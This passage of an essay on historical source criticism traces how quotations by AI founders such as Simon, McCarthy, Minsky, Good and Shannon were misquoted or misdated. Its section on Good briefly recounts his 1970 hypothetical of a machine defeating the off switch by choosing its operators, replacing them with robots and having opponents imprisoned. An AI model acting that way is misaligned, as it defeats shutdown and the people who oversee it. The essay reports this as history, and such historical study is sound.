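2. Read the whole passage, including anything the author refers back to. A phrase like "as I have argued earlier" means that part of the claim is on another page.

3. Fix the date and the occasion. A speech, its printed version and a reprint can have three different years. Find out who asked for the text and what question the author was answering.

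4. Identify who reports the words. The founder may have written them himself, a reporter may have heard them, or a later writer may be passing on something that everybody "knows".

5. Put the later versions in date order and compare them word by word. The first version with a change shows roughly when the quotation went wrong. Two versions with the same odd mistake probably share an origin, so they count as one witness.

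Sometimes the search fails at the first step. The accurate entry is then "earliest version found, 1984", because someone may still find an older one.

### Simon on any work a man can do

AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, a web page that scores old predictions about AI, attributes to Simon a 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. It sets the deadline at 1985 and marks the prediction as incorrect.

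Simon wrote the sentence in 1960. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon was writing for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of the business school at what is now Carnegie Mellon. The editors had asked him to answer the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He described how he expected business to look in 1985, so he was writing about jobs, for readers interested in management.

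Simon's original sentence, which Muehlhauser reprints, begins "Technologically, as I have argued earlier", and the next begins "Economically". Simon was contrasting what machines would be able to do with what firms would use them for. AGIRecord's version starts at "Machines", with a capital letter, so a reader can't tell there was a contrast.

The economic half depends on comparative advantage, an idea from the theory of trade. Work should go to whoever is relatively best at it, even if somebody else is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or settle 10 complaints, while a clerk can process 10 invoices or settle 5 complaints. The machine is better at both jobs. But every complaint it settles costs the firm ten invoices, and every complaint the clerk settles costs only two. If the clerk moves an hour from invoices to complaints, and the machine moves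 half an hour the other way, the firm settles as many complaints as before and processes 40 more invoices. (The numbers are invented.)

Simon applied this reasoning to the occupations of about 1980. He thought people would keep their greatest relative advantage in jobs with rough and varied physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem-solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. He expected them to spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it. This forecast is much more modest than the famous sentence suggests when quoted alone.

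Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level machines. The doubt is reasonable, but comparative advantage gives it little support. The clerk in the example keeps his job even though a machine does everything better than he does, so people could have kept a comparative advantage in 1980 even if machines had been able to do all their work. Simon's claim about technology, which turned out to be wrong, was as bold as it looks.

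The wording gives better reasons for caution. Simon wrote about machines in the plural, so a hundred machines, each built for one trade, would have fulfilled his prediction, whereas a human-level machine has to do the full range of intellectual work by itself. He also predicted only that machines would be capable of the work, and a capable machine might still be slow or cost ten times a clerk's wages. He did not predict that machines would outperform people, so the sentence is no evidence that he expected superhuman machines by 1980. Nor does it show whether he would have welcomed them or thought anyone needed to control them.

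Another passage from the essay, quoted by Langlois, suggests where Simon expected machines to gain most. Machines had already taken over heavy work and many simple, repetitive tasks. Among the advantages people still had in 1960, Simon put the brain first, as a flexible general-purpose problem-solver, followed by the senses and hands, and then by legs that can cross rough ground. In his forecast for twenty years later, people kept their advantage in only "some kinds" of unroutine problem-solving, and their ability to deal with the rough physical world moved to the top of the list. He evidently expected computers to take over a good deal of thinking before they could handle rough physical surroundings. Together, the two lists are better evidence of Simon's opinion about machine intelligence in 1960 than the famous sentence.

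Langlois calls the essay somewhat neglected and thinks its predictions about how people and machines would divide the work hold up remarkably well. One sentence from it is among the most quoted failed predictions in the history of AI, which suggests that few of the people who quote that sentence have read the rest of the essay.

The wrong year probably comes from a reprint. AGIRecord cites *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, a book Simon published in 1965, and McCorduck's memoir also puts the forecast in 1965. Another post in the series *This week in The History of AI* credits the sentence to a third title, *The New Science of Management Decision*, and dates it only to "the 1960s". A reader who found all of these might think Simon made the forecast three times. The error is hard to notice because twenty years after 1965 is 1985, the year the original essay set out to describe,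 although Simon's deadline for machines able to do any work was 1980.

### The summer at Dartmouth

McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon wrote the Dartmouth proposal in 1955 to get money for a summer's work. They wanted to learn how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems" in one summer.

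The words "one or more" make the claim far weaker. Suppose the authors gave each of the four problems a 30% chance of a significant advance that summer, and that the four were independent. The chance of an advance on at least one is then

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

and the chance of an advance on all four is

0.3⁴ = 0.8%

So the statement was compatible with being almost sure that there would be no advance on at least one of the four problems by September. Even an advance on all four would have left them unsolved.

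An early retelling of the Dartmouth plan is still close to the original. The science writer George Johnson, who attended the field's 1984 convention in Austin, Texas, describes the plan in *The State of the Art* (1984) as a conference to explore whether a machine could simulate intelligence. He observes that the meeting produced few tangible results, and adds that it lasted only two months. Johnson offers its short length as an excuse, while later writers treat it as proof of arrogance.

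Johnson counts Simon and Newell among the organisers, but they only visited for a few days. A reader who combined his list with a stronger version of the summer claim would attribute that claim to two men who didn't write the proposal.

A *Booklist* review of a popular history by Luke Dormehl gives a stronger version, in which computer scientists at the 1956 conference claimed they needed only one summer to prove the worth of independently thinking computers. The reviewer may have compressed what Dormehl wrote, so his book needs checking before the claim is attributed to him.

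| Version | Who makes the claim | What one summer would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, 1955 | Four people applying for a grant | A significant advance on one or more of several problems, given a well-chosen group |
| *Booklist* review | Computer scientists at the 1956 conference | Proof of the worth of computers that think independently |
| The familiar story | The founders in general | A solution to the problem of thought |

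Each row differs slightly from the one above. A list of problems becomes a single goal, the condition about choosing the right people disappears, and a hopeful sentence in a grant application becomes something the whole field announced. The table shows how the claim could have grown, but it doesn't establish that the familiar story came from this review. People were probably telling it earlier.

McCarthy told Johnson in 1984 that progress had been slower than he had hoped, "but perhaps not slower than I expected", and that he hadn't thought the problems were almost solved. Hindsight bias would produce this kind of recollection, so it deserves less weight. It does agree with the wording of the 1955 proposal, which leaves plenty of room for hard problems. But that modest wording doesn't show that McCarthy and his co-authors were cautious. They were too hopeful about a summer's work, as he later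 admitted, though nothing in the proposal suggests that they expected to finish the job.

The text is easy to find. Rubin's *AI Reading List* cites a three-page reprint in *AI Magazine* from 2006. A writer who uses the reprint should still date the claim to 1955.

### Who called the brain a meat machine?

People often credit Minsky with calling the brain a "meat machine". The wording varies a good deal for such a short remark.

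| Date | Where it appears | Wording | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Darrach, in *Life* | "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat" | Minsky, in a reporter's quotation |
| 1979 | McCorduck's book | "Meat Machines" | Nobody; it is a chapter title |
| Summer 1984 | Bolter | "meat machine" | AI specialists of about 1964 |
| 1984 | Johnson | "meat machine" | Minsky, who "once" used it |
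| 1995 | IEEE Computer Society | "The brain happens to be a meat machine." | Minsky |
| 2003 | McCarty | "the brain is a machine made of meat" | Minsky |
| By 2008 | Weizenbaum, reposted by Anthony | "the brain is merely a meat machine" | Minsky |
| 2010 | The Stranger | "The brain is just a computer made of meat" | Minsky |

The earliest version attributed to Minsky found so far is therefore in Darrach's article, and another interviewee accused Darrach of inventing quotations. This version mentions meat and a computer but does not contain the two-word phrase.

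The phrase was in print by 1979, when McCorduck used it as the title of her fourth chapter. She doesn't mention Minsky in her summary of the chapter, which covers early attempts to link brains with machines, including Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's work on nerve cells as logical switches. She may name him in the chapter itself, so the next places to look are the chapter and the transcript of her interview with him.

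In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, J. David Bolter (1984) wrote that AI specialists twenty years earlier had spoken of replacing the human mind, a "meat machine", with more efficient electronic models, and of creating a new species. This version matters most for attitudes to superhuman machines, because it connects the phrase to a plan to supersede people. It is also hard to use as evidence, because Bolter gives no date more exact than twenty years ago and attributes the phrase to no particular person, though he mentions "Minsky and his colleagues" in the sentence before.

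Johnson was more specific about the speaker but not about the occasion. Both versions are dated 1984, but Bolter's is probably a little older, because Johnson's chapter is about a convention held after Bolter's summer issue was due out. That November, the philosopher John Searle could use the phrase in the title of a BBC radio lecture comparing brains and computers, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (Searle, 1984), and expect listeners to understand it. The phrase was in common use by then, and common sayings tend to be attributed to the most famous person who might have said them.

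IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky*, a biography from 1995, lists the sentence under "Quotations" without a source. The words "happens to be" also occur in Darrach's version in *Life*. Somebody may have shortened the *Life* sentence and kept those three words. Minsky may also have liked putting it that way, in which case Darrach heard him correctly, and the shared wording isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

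Even people who were careful about sources took Minsky's remark about meat for granted. McCarty (2003), in *source of a Minsky-ism?*, asked a scholars' mailing list where Minsky had described the brain as a modelling machine. He said he didn't need the more famous meat remark, and he gave no reference for it.

Minsky wrote none of these texts, and none of them cites a place where he wrote the words. He probably did say something of the kind, perhaps often, since it suits his taste for provocation and two writers had heard or read it by the mid-1980s. But the evidence shows only that *Life* quoted him in 1970 as calling the brain a computer made of meat.

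Small differences in wording change the tone. In *Life* the brain is "just" a computer, which sounds dismissive, but it also "happens to be" made of meat, which suggests that the material is an accident and that others might do as well. The Stranger's *From HuffPo* (2010) reproduces a version that has "just" without "happens to be". The same passage is unreliable on dates, since it calls Francis Crick's *Of Molecules and Men* (1966) "subsequent" to a book of the 1990s. Anthony (2026) reposted a passage with "merely" by Joseph Weizenbaum, the critic of AI from Minsky's own university, without naming him. Weizenbaum wrote that Minsky still held the belief, but he died in 2008, so "still" describes that year at the latest. He went on to build a moral argument on the word "meat", because people may eat meat or throw it in the garbage, whereas living flesh deserves respect. The argument depends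 on Minsky having chosen the word with contempt, and nobody can judge his tone from a sentence without a source.

Minsky's own essays give a different impression. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) refers casually to "computers in your head" that turn sound into parts of words, so he certainly thought of the brain as machinery. But he also calls our notions of the mind primitive, and suggests that the networks in human minds are probably more complex than any other structure science had considered. So he didn't think brains were simple, even if he had once called them just computers. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) is another source for his opinion with a known date. Smith, in *Comments on AI Quotes*, objects to a line from it by citing dictionary definitions of "machine", several of which require a designer. Smith names the book he is arguing with, which is useful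 even to readers who disagree with him.

The remark about meat bears only on whether superhuman machines are possible. Someone who thinks the brain is a kind of machine will find it easier to believe that people can build another one, or a better one, but might still expect it to take five hundred years.

The IEEE Computer Society biography prints a second, much more useful quotation directly below that one. In it, Minsky calls it unreasonable to think that machines could become almost as intelligent as people and then stop, or that people would always keep up with them. He leaves open whether people could keep some control, "assuming that we would want to", but says that the presence of superior minds would completely change what people do and hope for either way.

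The biography gives no date for this quotation, which probably comes from the article on artificial intelligence that Minsky wrote for *Scientific American* in 1966. A careless reader might take it for an opinion from 1995. If a copy of the magazine confirms the earlier source, the quotation is contemporaneous evidence in Minsky's own words, four years older than the *Life* article and not reported through Darrach. It would show that he expected machines to surpass people if they ever came close, and that he had thought about control without settling the question. People quoting the passage are most likely to omit the half-sentence about whether we would want control, and without it he sounds much more worried.

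### Praise from Herbert Simon, March 2004

The publisher's page for the second edition of McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* has a recommendation from Simon, who calls the book "the most reliable source on the first couple of decades". It is signed "Herbert A. Simon, March 2004", but Simon died in February 2001. *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001*, a page about his work, cites Feigenbaum's 2001 obituary of him in *Science*.

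The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln prints the same recommendation with the same date, but it isn't an independent source. Both versions are missing the opening, so they begin with "my money" (presumably "For my money"), and both have the same stray doubled quotation marks. The bookseller must have copied the publisher's text, or both copied a common file.

The other dates in that text are unreliable too. It dates a *Nature* review to April 2004, while McCorduck's own page about the book gives 19 February 2004. The wording also differs slightly. McCorduck's version starts with "In summary" and has "a story told with verve", while the publisher's has "a story told here with verve". Somebody evidently retyped or tidied these recommendations before the booksellers got them.

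The date may be the book's publication date. A book-recommendation site dates McCorduck's second edition to 17 March 2004, and someone might have entered that month beside an undated recommendation. This would explain the date beside Simon's line but not the wrong month beside the review in *Nature*, so it is only a guess.

Simon may well have written the recommendation. McCorduck's page quotes an email he sent her a few months before his death, probably in the second half of 2000, urging her to get the book back into print. He wrote that more machines were thinking every day and that he expected all of them to want a copy: "Soccer robots alone should account for a first printing." The part she quotes doesn't include the recommendation, which could come from elsewhere in the email, from a different letter, or from something he published. Her papers at Carnegie Mellon and the cover of the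 2004 edition are the obvious places to look for it.

Until somebody finds it, a writer can cite the sentence as "attributed to Simon by the publisher, original date unknown". The quotation is poor support for the book's accuracy anyway, because Simon is one of the book's heroes and had commented on the draft. The email is slightly more interesting for the history of attitudes, because in it Simon still says, near the end of his life, that machines think, although he was joking and trying to cheer up a friend about her sales.

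### Which way the errors lean

The changes to Simon's sentence and to the Dartmouth proposal make the founders seem more confident than they were. The Dartmouth change is larger, because it turns an expectation of some progress into one of complete success. Quoting Simon's forecast without the economics leaves his claim about technology intact but hides how ordinary he expected working life to remain.

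Misdating Simon's forecast to 1965 instead of 1960 changes how confident he seems. In 1960 he still had most of the ten years he had given a computer to become chess champion. By 1965 he had only two years left and programs still played badly, so a new and much bigger forecast would have looked reckless.

Fewer of the errors here make a quotation more alarming. Quoting the "pets" remark without mentioning the dispute over *Life* has that effect, and quoting Shannon's comparison of people with dogs without his other comments can too. Leaving out Minsky's doubt about whether we would want control would also make a probably authentic quotation more alarming.

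Minsky's remark about brains and meat sounds more contemptuous of people when those quoting it drop "happens to be" or add "merely". A reader may then conclude that he didn't care what machines did to people, but a remark about what brains are made of can't support a claim about what he valued.

The date on Simon's praise for McCorduck is the only error of the group that leaves his opinions about machines untouched.

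Four cases can't show how common each kind of error is, especially as they are well known partly because the distortions are so large. The errors probably tend to make researchers sound more confident because a writer looking for a failed promise wants a famous name, a deadline and a short sentence, and qualifications get in the way. A founder's view that a summer might be enough for some progress on one problem out of four is of little use to that writer.

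## Memoirs and late interviews that state changed opinions

In a memoir or late interview, a founder of the field may report what he used to think or say what he thinks now, so a reader can assign an opinion to the wrong year even when the quotation is correctly dated. In an invented example, a founder tells an interviewer in 1990, "In 1960 we expected the machines to be our servants", then adds, "They'll be our successors." The first remark is retrospective evidence of what he thought in 1960, while the second is contemporaneous evidence of what he thought in 1990 and no evidence about 1960. Readers often mistake a remark like the second for a belief the field started with, because the speaker is a founder and the rest of the interview is about the old days.

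The tense usually shows whether someone is giving a current opinion or recalling a past one, but the word "always" combines the two. Someone who says "I've always thought so" is saying what he thinks now and also claiming that he thought it in the past. Only the claim about the past depends on his memory, so it needs checking against documents.

A writer can prevent much of the confusion by giving one date for a current opinion and two for a recollection, as in "Minsky, recalling in 1997 what he thought around 1970".

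### Good replaces a word

Good began his 1965 paper with the sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In the paper's most quoted paragraph, he calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Quotations often omit this condition, but the documentary filmmaker James Barrat includes it (Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*).

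The paper is somewhat older than its publication date. According to Good's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he based it on talks of October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. He finished the draft seven months before President Kennedy's assassination, one of the 1960s crises that Barrat suggests may have turned Good's mind towards machines that could rescue people. Good had already described the "explosion" of machine intelligence in 1959.

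In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In it he quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and added that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

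Nobody read the statement aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, had a copy. After Good died in 2009, she told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and a few days later she found the copy and gave it to Barrat. He printed the passage in his book, fifteen years after Good wrote it.

The public therefore has these words only through Barrat. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* confirms the award and its year, but its short biography lacks the passage. A longer biography from the same society, which includes Good's comments in brackets, lacks it too. That is hardly evidence against Barrat, because the latest publication by Good listed there is from 1993, so the biography may well predate 1998.

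Barrat makes small mistakes elsewhere, such as giving Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916 and placing him in Hut 18 instead of Hut 8 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. But he had a paper copy of the 1998 statement, and part of its text can be checked against the 1965 paper. It quotes two sentences from that paper, the one about survival and one about people building the machine in their own image, and both match the original apart from a hyphen. A photograph of Pendleton's copy would still be useful.

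### Why an admitted change of mind is good evidence

Good's statement runs against hindsight bias, because he quoted his old opinion and then corrected it.

Suppose the 1965 paper had been lost, and a reader had only the 1998 statement and thought it equally likely that Good had or hadn't held the hopeful view. If he had held it, there might be a 20% chance that he would bring it up decades later in order to take it back. If he hadn't, there might be a 1% chance that he would invent or misremember it. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises the probability from 50% to 95%. (These figures are invented.)

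The statement is also good evidence of what he thought in 1998, because he gained nothing by it and was correcting the most famous sentence of his own paper. But the biography is playful and uses the word "suspects". Read literally, the corrected sentence makes human extinction depend on building the machine, as if nothing else could cause it. He presumably meant that the machine would cause extinction. He worded the sentence for effect, and it shouldn't be used to derive a probability.

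### What Good actually changed his mind about

Good had written about the danger for almost forty years before he made the statement, though Barrat calls it a U-turn and says he had always grouped Good with the optimists. In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Good said that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

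Good went much further in 1970. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he emphasised both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. In the paper itself, he explained why being ready to switch off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and later imprisoned.

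| Date | The danger Good described | What he thought people could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Extermination of the human race | Give the machines the aim of serving people |
| 1965 | A machine that isn't docile | Learn from a docile machine how to control it |
| 1970 | Machines take over, and people become redundant and finally extinct | Start an association, and discuss safeguards thoroughly by 1980 |
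| 1982 | Nobody has solved the philosophical problems behind an ethical machine | Perhaps build the machine first and ask it to solve them |
| 1998 | Extinction | Nothing, because countries compete |

The right-hand column changes far more than the middle one. In 1970 Good mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" based on computerised international cooperation, but in 1998 he said that international competition made the machines impossible to stop. On this evidence, he always thought superhuman machines were possible and dangerous, but he lost confidence that people would manage the danger.

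It is less clear how bad he thought extinction would be. In 1970 he argued that if machines couldn't be conscious, a world containing only machines would have zero value, and that this would be better than many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery. The comparison with lemmings sounds like dismay, but his earlier argument suggests he may have thought extinction less bad than most readers would.

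Virginia Tech, Good's last university, reissued the opening pages of his 1965 paper as a technical report, and its catalogue gives the date of issue as 5 March 2005. The abstract still begins with the line about "survival". A reprint notice further down gives the original year, but anyone who copied only the catalogue date would wrongly conclude that Good, hopeful in 1965 and despairing in 1998, was hopeful again at 88.

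### Shannon and the dogs

Shannon's case looks similar, but he never said that he had changed his mind. In 1963 he said that machines taking over was a distant problem, if people ever had to face it. In August 1987 *Omni* published an interview with him that seems much more extreme. *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987) reprints it in a slightly different form. Shannon probably gave the interview in 1986, because he refers to a 1985 conference in Brighton as last year's.

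Liversidge asked Shannon whether it depressed him that chess computers were getting so strong. "I am rooting for machines," Shannon answered. "I have always been on the machines' side." His wife, Betty, remarked that some people got very angry when he said that. Shannon said he didn't know whether machines would replace people, but that they might do almost everything better within a century or so.

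Liversidge then asked about whether people are machines and whether robots could be friends. Shannon said he could easily imagine being friends with a robot. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and he could visualise a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

The two interviews hardly conflict on timing. A century is a long way off, so someone who expected machines to overtake people by about 2087 could have said exactly what Shannon said in 1963. In 1987 he still doubted whether it would happen at all, saying "I don't know". He spoke more plainly in the later interview about whether it was possible, and he cheerfully took a side, which he had not done in the 1963 remark. That attitude may have been new, or he may not have mentioned it earlier.

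The only claim about the past in these answers is Shannon's statement that he had "always" been on the machines' side. A *Vogue* profile can help to test it. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, quotes him telling the magazine that machines would in the long run be "a boon to humanity, and the point is to make them so". This partly supports his claim, but it shows enthusiasm for what machines would do for people, which isn't the same as taking the machines' side against them. The chapter gives no year for the profile. Shannon talks in it about robots exploring the moon, which suggests the 1960s, and checking the magazine itself would settle the date.

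Claude Shannon was joking about human obsolescence at least three years before *Omni* printed his interview. In 1984 he proposed four goals for AI to reach by 2001: a chess program that was world champion, a poem accepted by the *New Yorker*, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a program whose stock picks beat the prime interest rate. He wrote that reaching them could begin the "phase-out" of a stupid and militant human race in favour of the computer. His biographers think he was only half joking.

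The biography also quotes him telling "a later interviewer" that people will invent machines smarter than themselves and so no longer be useful. He introduces this with "I believe that today", but the chapter doesn't date the interview, so we can't yet tell whether he said it before or after the other quotations.

### What happened to the Omni quotation

Most people now know Shannon's remarks as a single quotation, in which he visualises a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans and adds that he is rooting for the machines. In the original interview, he said he was rooting for the machines in an answer about chess computers, and made the comparison with dogs three questions later, when the conversation was about friendship. Joined in reverse order, the two remarks make him seem to hope that robots will surpass us.

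The joined version probably comes from the magazine, because Omni's *Claude Elwood Shannon* has "I can visualize a time" and the joined version also has "a time", while the reprint has "sometime". But the joined version drops "can", which turns something Shannon was able to imagine into something he foresaw.

The joined version was circulating within days of Shannon's death in February 2001. Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, sent it to a mailing list, still crediting *Omni* and giving the year 1987. In (Roughly) Daily's *I visualize a time when we will be to robots what dogs* (2022), it is an undated headline above a picture of Shannon with Theseus, the maze-solving mechanical mouse he built around 1950. Shannon made the remark thirty years after the Dartmouth workshop, when he had retired and owned a large collection of chess machines. It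 is therefore no evidence that he held this opinion when he built the mouse, or that he went to Dartmouth, as one of the four men who proposed the workshop, wanting machines to win. A reader who sees only the undated headline and the picture could easily conclude both.

TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents the same words as "a warning about superintelligent AI". Shannon said he was rooting for the machines, and people don't usually root for what they are warning against. Readers may find the prospect alarming, but his words don't express alarm.

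Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* says Shannon believed that machines can think but doubted that they "would take over". The profile appeared in 2017, but Horgan dates the interview behind it to 1989, two years after *Omni*. Shannon therefore doubted a takeover in 1963 and again in 1989, before and after his remark about dogs in *Omni*. He may have wavered, but more likely he thought machines would become far more capable than people and didn't expect them to seize power. The comparison with dogs fits this reading, since people who keep dogs seldom think of themselves as having conquered them.

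### Simon looks back on a thinking machine

Simon published his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, in 1991. In its best-known passage on AI, he recalls that by the beginning of 1956 he and Newell had invented a program that could think about things other than numbers, and had thereby solved the old problem of how matter can have the properties of mind. This is a large claim, but it isn't a claim that machines equalled people or would surpass them, since a program can think about logic, in Simon's sense, and be useless at everything else.

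Documents from the 1950s support the part about thinking. In the November 1957 lecture, Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", a sentence Muehlhauser reprints. In 1956 he had written to the philosopher Bertrand Russell about the program's proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's work on logic. Russell replied that he was delighted to learn that machinery could do the job. The letters confirm that Simon was proud of the program and thought a logician should know about it, but they don't show what he expected machines to do next.

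The part about mind and matter is harder to match to the printed lecture. The closest passage is a remark near the end that the new research would give people a deeper understanding of their own minds. That is a hope about psychology, a much weaker claim than having "solved" the problem. The lecture doesn't show whether Simon thought in 1956 that he had solved it or came to describe his work that way over the following thirty-five years.

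The lecture is better evidence of Simon's early opinion on superhuman machines than his 1991 autobiography. In 1958, just before the sentence about understanding our minds, he and Newell wrote that people would have to consider their role in a world where machines outstripped their intellectual power and speed. They clearly expected machines to surpass people, though they gave no date and proposed no precautions.

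Simon's autobiography also can't independently confirm stories that were already in print. McCorduck had published Feigenbaum's anecdote about the thinking machine twelve years earlier, and Simon, who couldn't confirm it then, had read her draft. If he was surer of it later in life, it was probably because he had read her account.

Simon's late opinions agree with his early ones at least on whether machines think. He said in 1957 that they did, and he said so again, with a joke, in his email to McCorduck in about 2000. Because his opinion stayed the same, a reader who confuses what he thought in 1991 with what he remembered thinking earlier will not be misled much on this question.

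### Minsky's robot children

In a 1994 article for *Scientific American*, Minsky asked whether robots would inherit the earth and answered that they would, but that they would be our children. He argued that people would seek longer lives and better minds by replacing worn-out parts of their bodies, and eventually their brains, with artificial ones. The heirs he described are therefore partly rebuilt people, which makes the inheritance sound much less hostile than a takeover.

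Minsky was arguing for this in 1994, not reporting what he had thought in 1960. The same is true of his remark to Horgan the year before that people should create beings smarter than themselves. Together they are good evidence of whether he thought, in the early 1990s, that such beings were possible and desirable. They don't show whether he already welcomed machine successors when he and McCarthy started their project at MIT.

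Minsky evidently held part of this opinion by the late 1960s, namely that machines would surpass people if they ever came close to matching them. *The Mind of the Machine*, an earlier essay whose writer refers to "the late 1960s" as the present, quotes his remark that it is unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. The essay roughly dates the remark, which the IEEE Computer Society's biography of Minsky leaves undated.

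The essay also quotes Minsky, in a passage the biography doesn't include, as saying that it is "hard to say how close we are to this threshold", and that once machines cross it the world will not be the same. This is the best support so far for his later claim to have been a realist about timing around 1970, but it is hard to reconcile with the three to eight years that *Life* attributed to him or with his confident textbook forecast of 1967. He seems to have expressed both caution and confidence within a year or two.

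There is much less evidence from the 1960s about whether Minsky thought such machines would be good. The only evidence is half a sentence in the biography's version about whether people would want to keep control of the machines. It is consistent with his later description of robots as our children, but equally consistent with his being undecided. If the warnings in *Life* are genuine, he became much more optimistic between 1970 and 1993, but if Darrach made them up, Minsky may never have changed his mind. We can't tell which from the 1994 article, because in it he was making a case for the future.

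When Minsky did look back, he mostly talked about methods. In his autobiographical chapter in *Smart Machines* (Minsky 1996), he remembers the 1960s as a struggle to give a robot sight. One researcher tried to find the edges of objects and another their surfaces, but no single method worked dependably. Combining several methods made the robot more robust, but he says that neither it nor its descendants were ever really reliable. He recalls that theoretical progress began to slow by the late 1970s, and that he started to wonder what had gone wrong. In the 2011 film interview, he said that the work started by his long 1961 paper kept developing until the mid-1980s. The two accounts concern slightly different things, but they put the end of the good years perhaps five years apart, and neither would be safe to use for dating a change in his expectations.

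The chapter's only recollection that bears on control is Minsky's account of reading H. G. Wells as a boy, and later the science fiction magazines, with writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. He came to know many of these writers and considered them the most important original thinkers in the culture. He had no obvious reason to make this up, and hindsight is unlikely to have created it. So he had almost certainly met the idea of machines escaping human control long before anybody interviewed him, and if he said little about it in his technical papers, it wasn't because he was unaware of it.

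### What to ask of a memoir

Knowing which documents the author consulted is the most useful check on a recalled opinion. Good quoted his 1965 paper accurately, so his account of his old opinion is as reliable as the paper. Shannon was chatting at home and had only his memory to go on when he said "always". When a memoir reprints an old letter, it is better to cite the letter, with its own date, and treat the text around it as later comment. If it contains no such documents, any date more precise than a decade needs support from a document of the period.

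A reader should also consider whose interests an account serves, including those of the person who reports it. Simon's passage about mind and matter supports his and Newell's claim to a great discovery. Good's revision is valuable largely because it serves no such interest. But Barrat, who reported it, was writing a book about how AI could end the human era, and he was pleased to find from the statement that he and Good agreed. He therefore had a motive to make Good's change of mind look sharper than it was, and the change does look less sharp beside the passages from 1959 and 1970. An author's frankness on other subjects is only modest reassurance that an account is accurate. Simon sent McCorduck a draft of his autobiography that surprised her with what he confessed about his feelings for women, but he could still have misdated an idea.

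The next step is to list what happened between the original opinion and the later account. By 1998 the Cold War was over, and with it the emergency that had made an ultraintelligent machine seem necessary for survival. A computer had also beaten the world chess champion the year before, which may have impressed I. J. Good, a former county champion, though he didn't mention it. By 1987 shops were selling chess machines that could beat a good amateur, and Liversidge's question about them prompted Shannon's remarks.

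The list should continue up to the reader's own day. Shannon's biographers judged his four goals of 1984 about half right, because a computer had beaten the world chess champion and computers were handling most of the world's stock trading. His line about phasing out the human race will probably sound more like a prophecy to people who read it now, although he wrote it as a joke.
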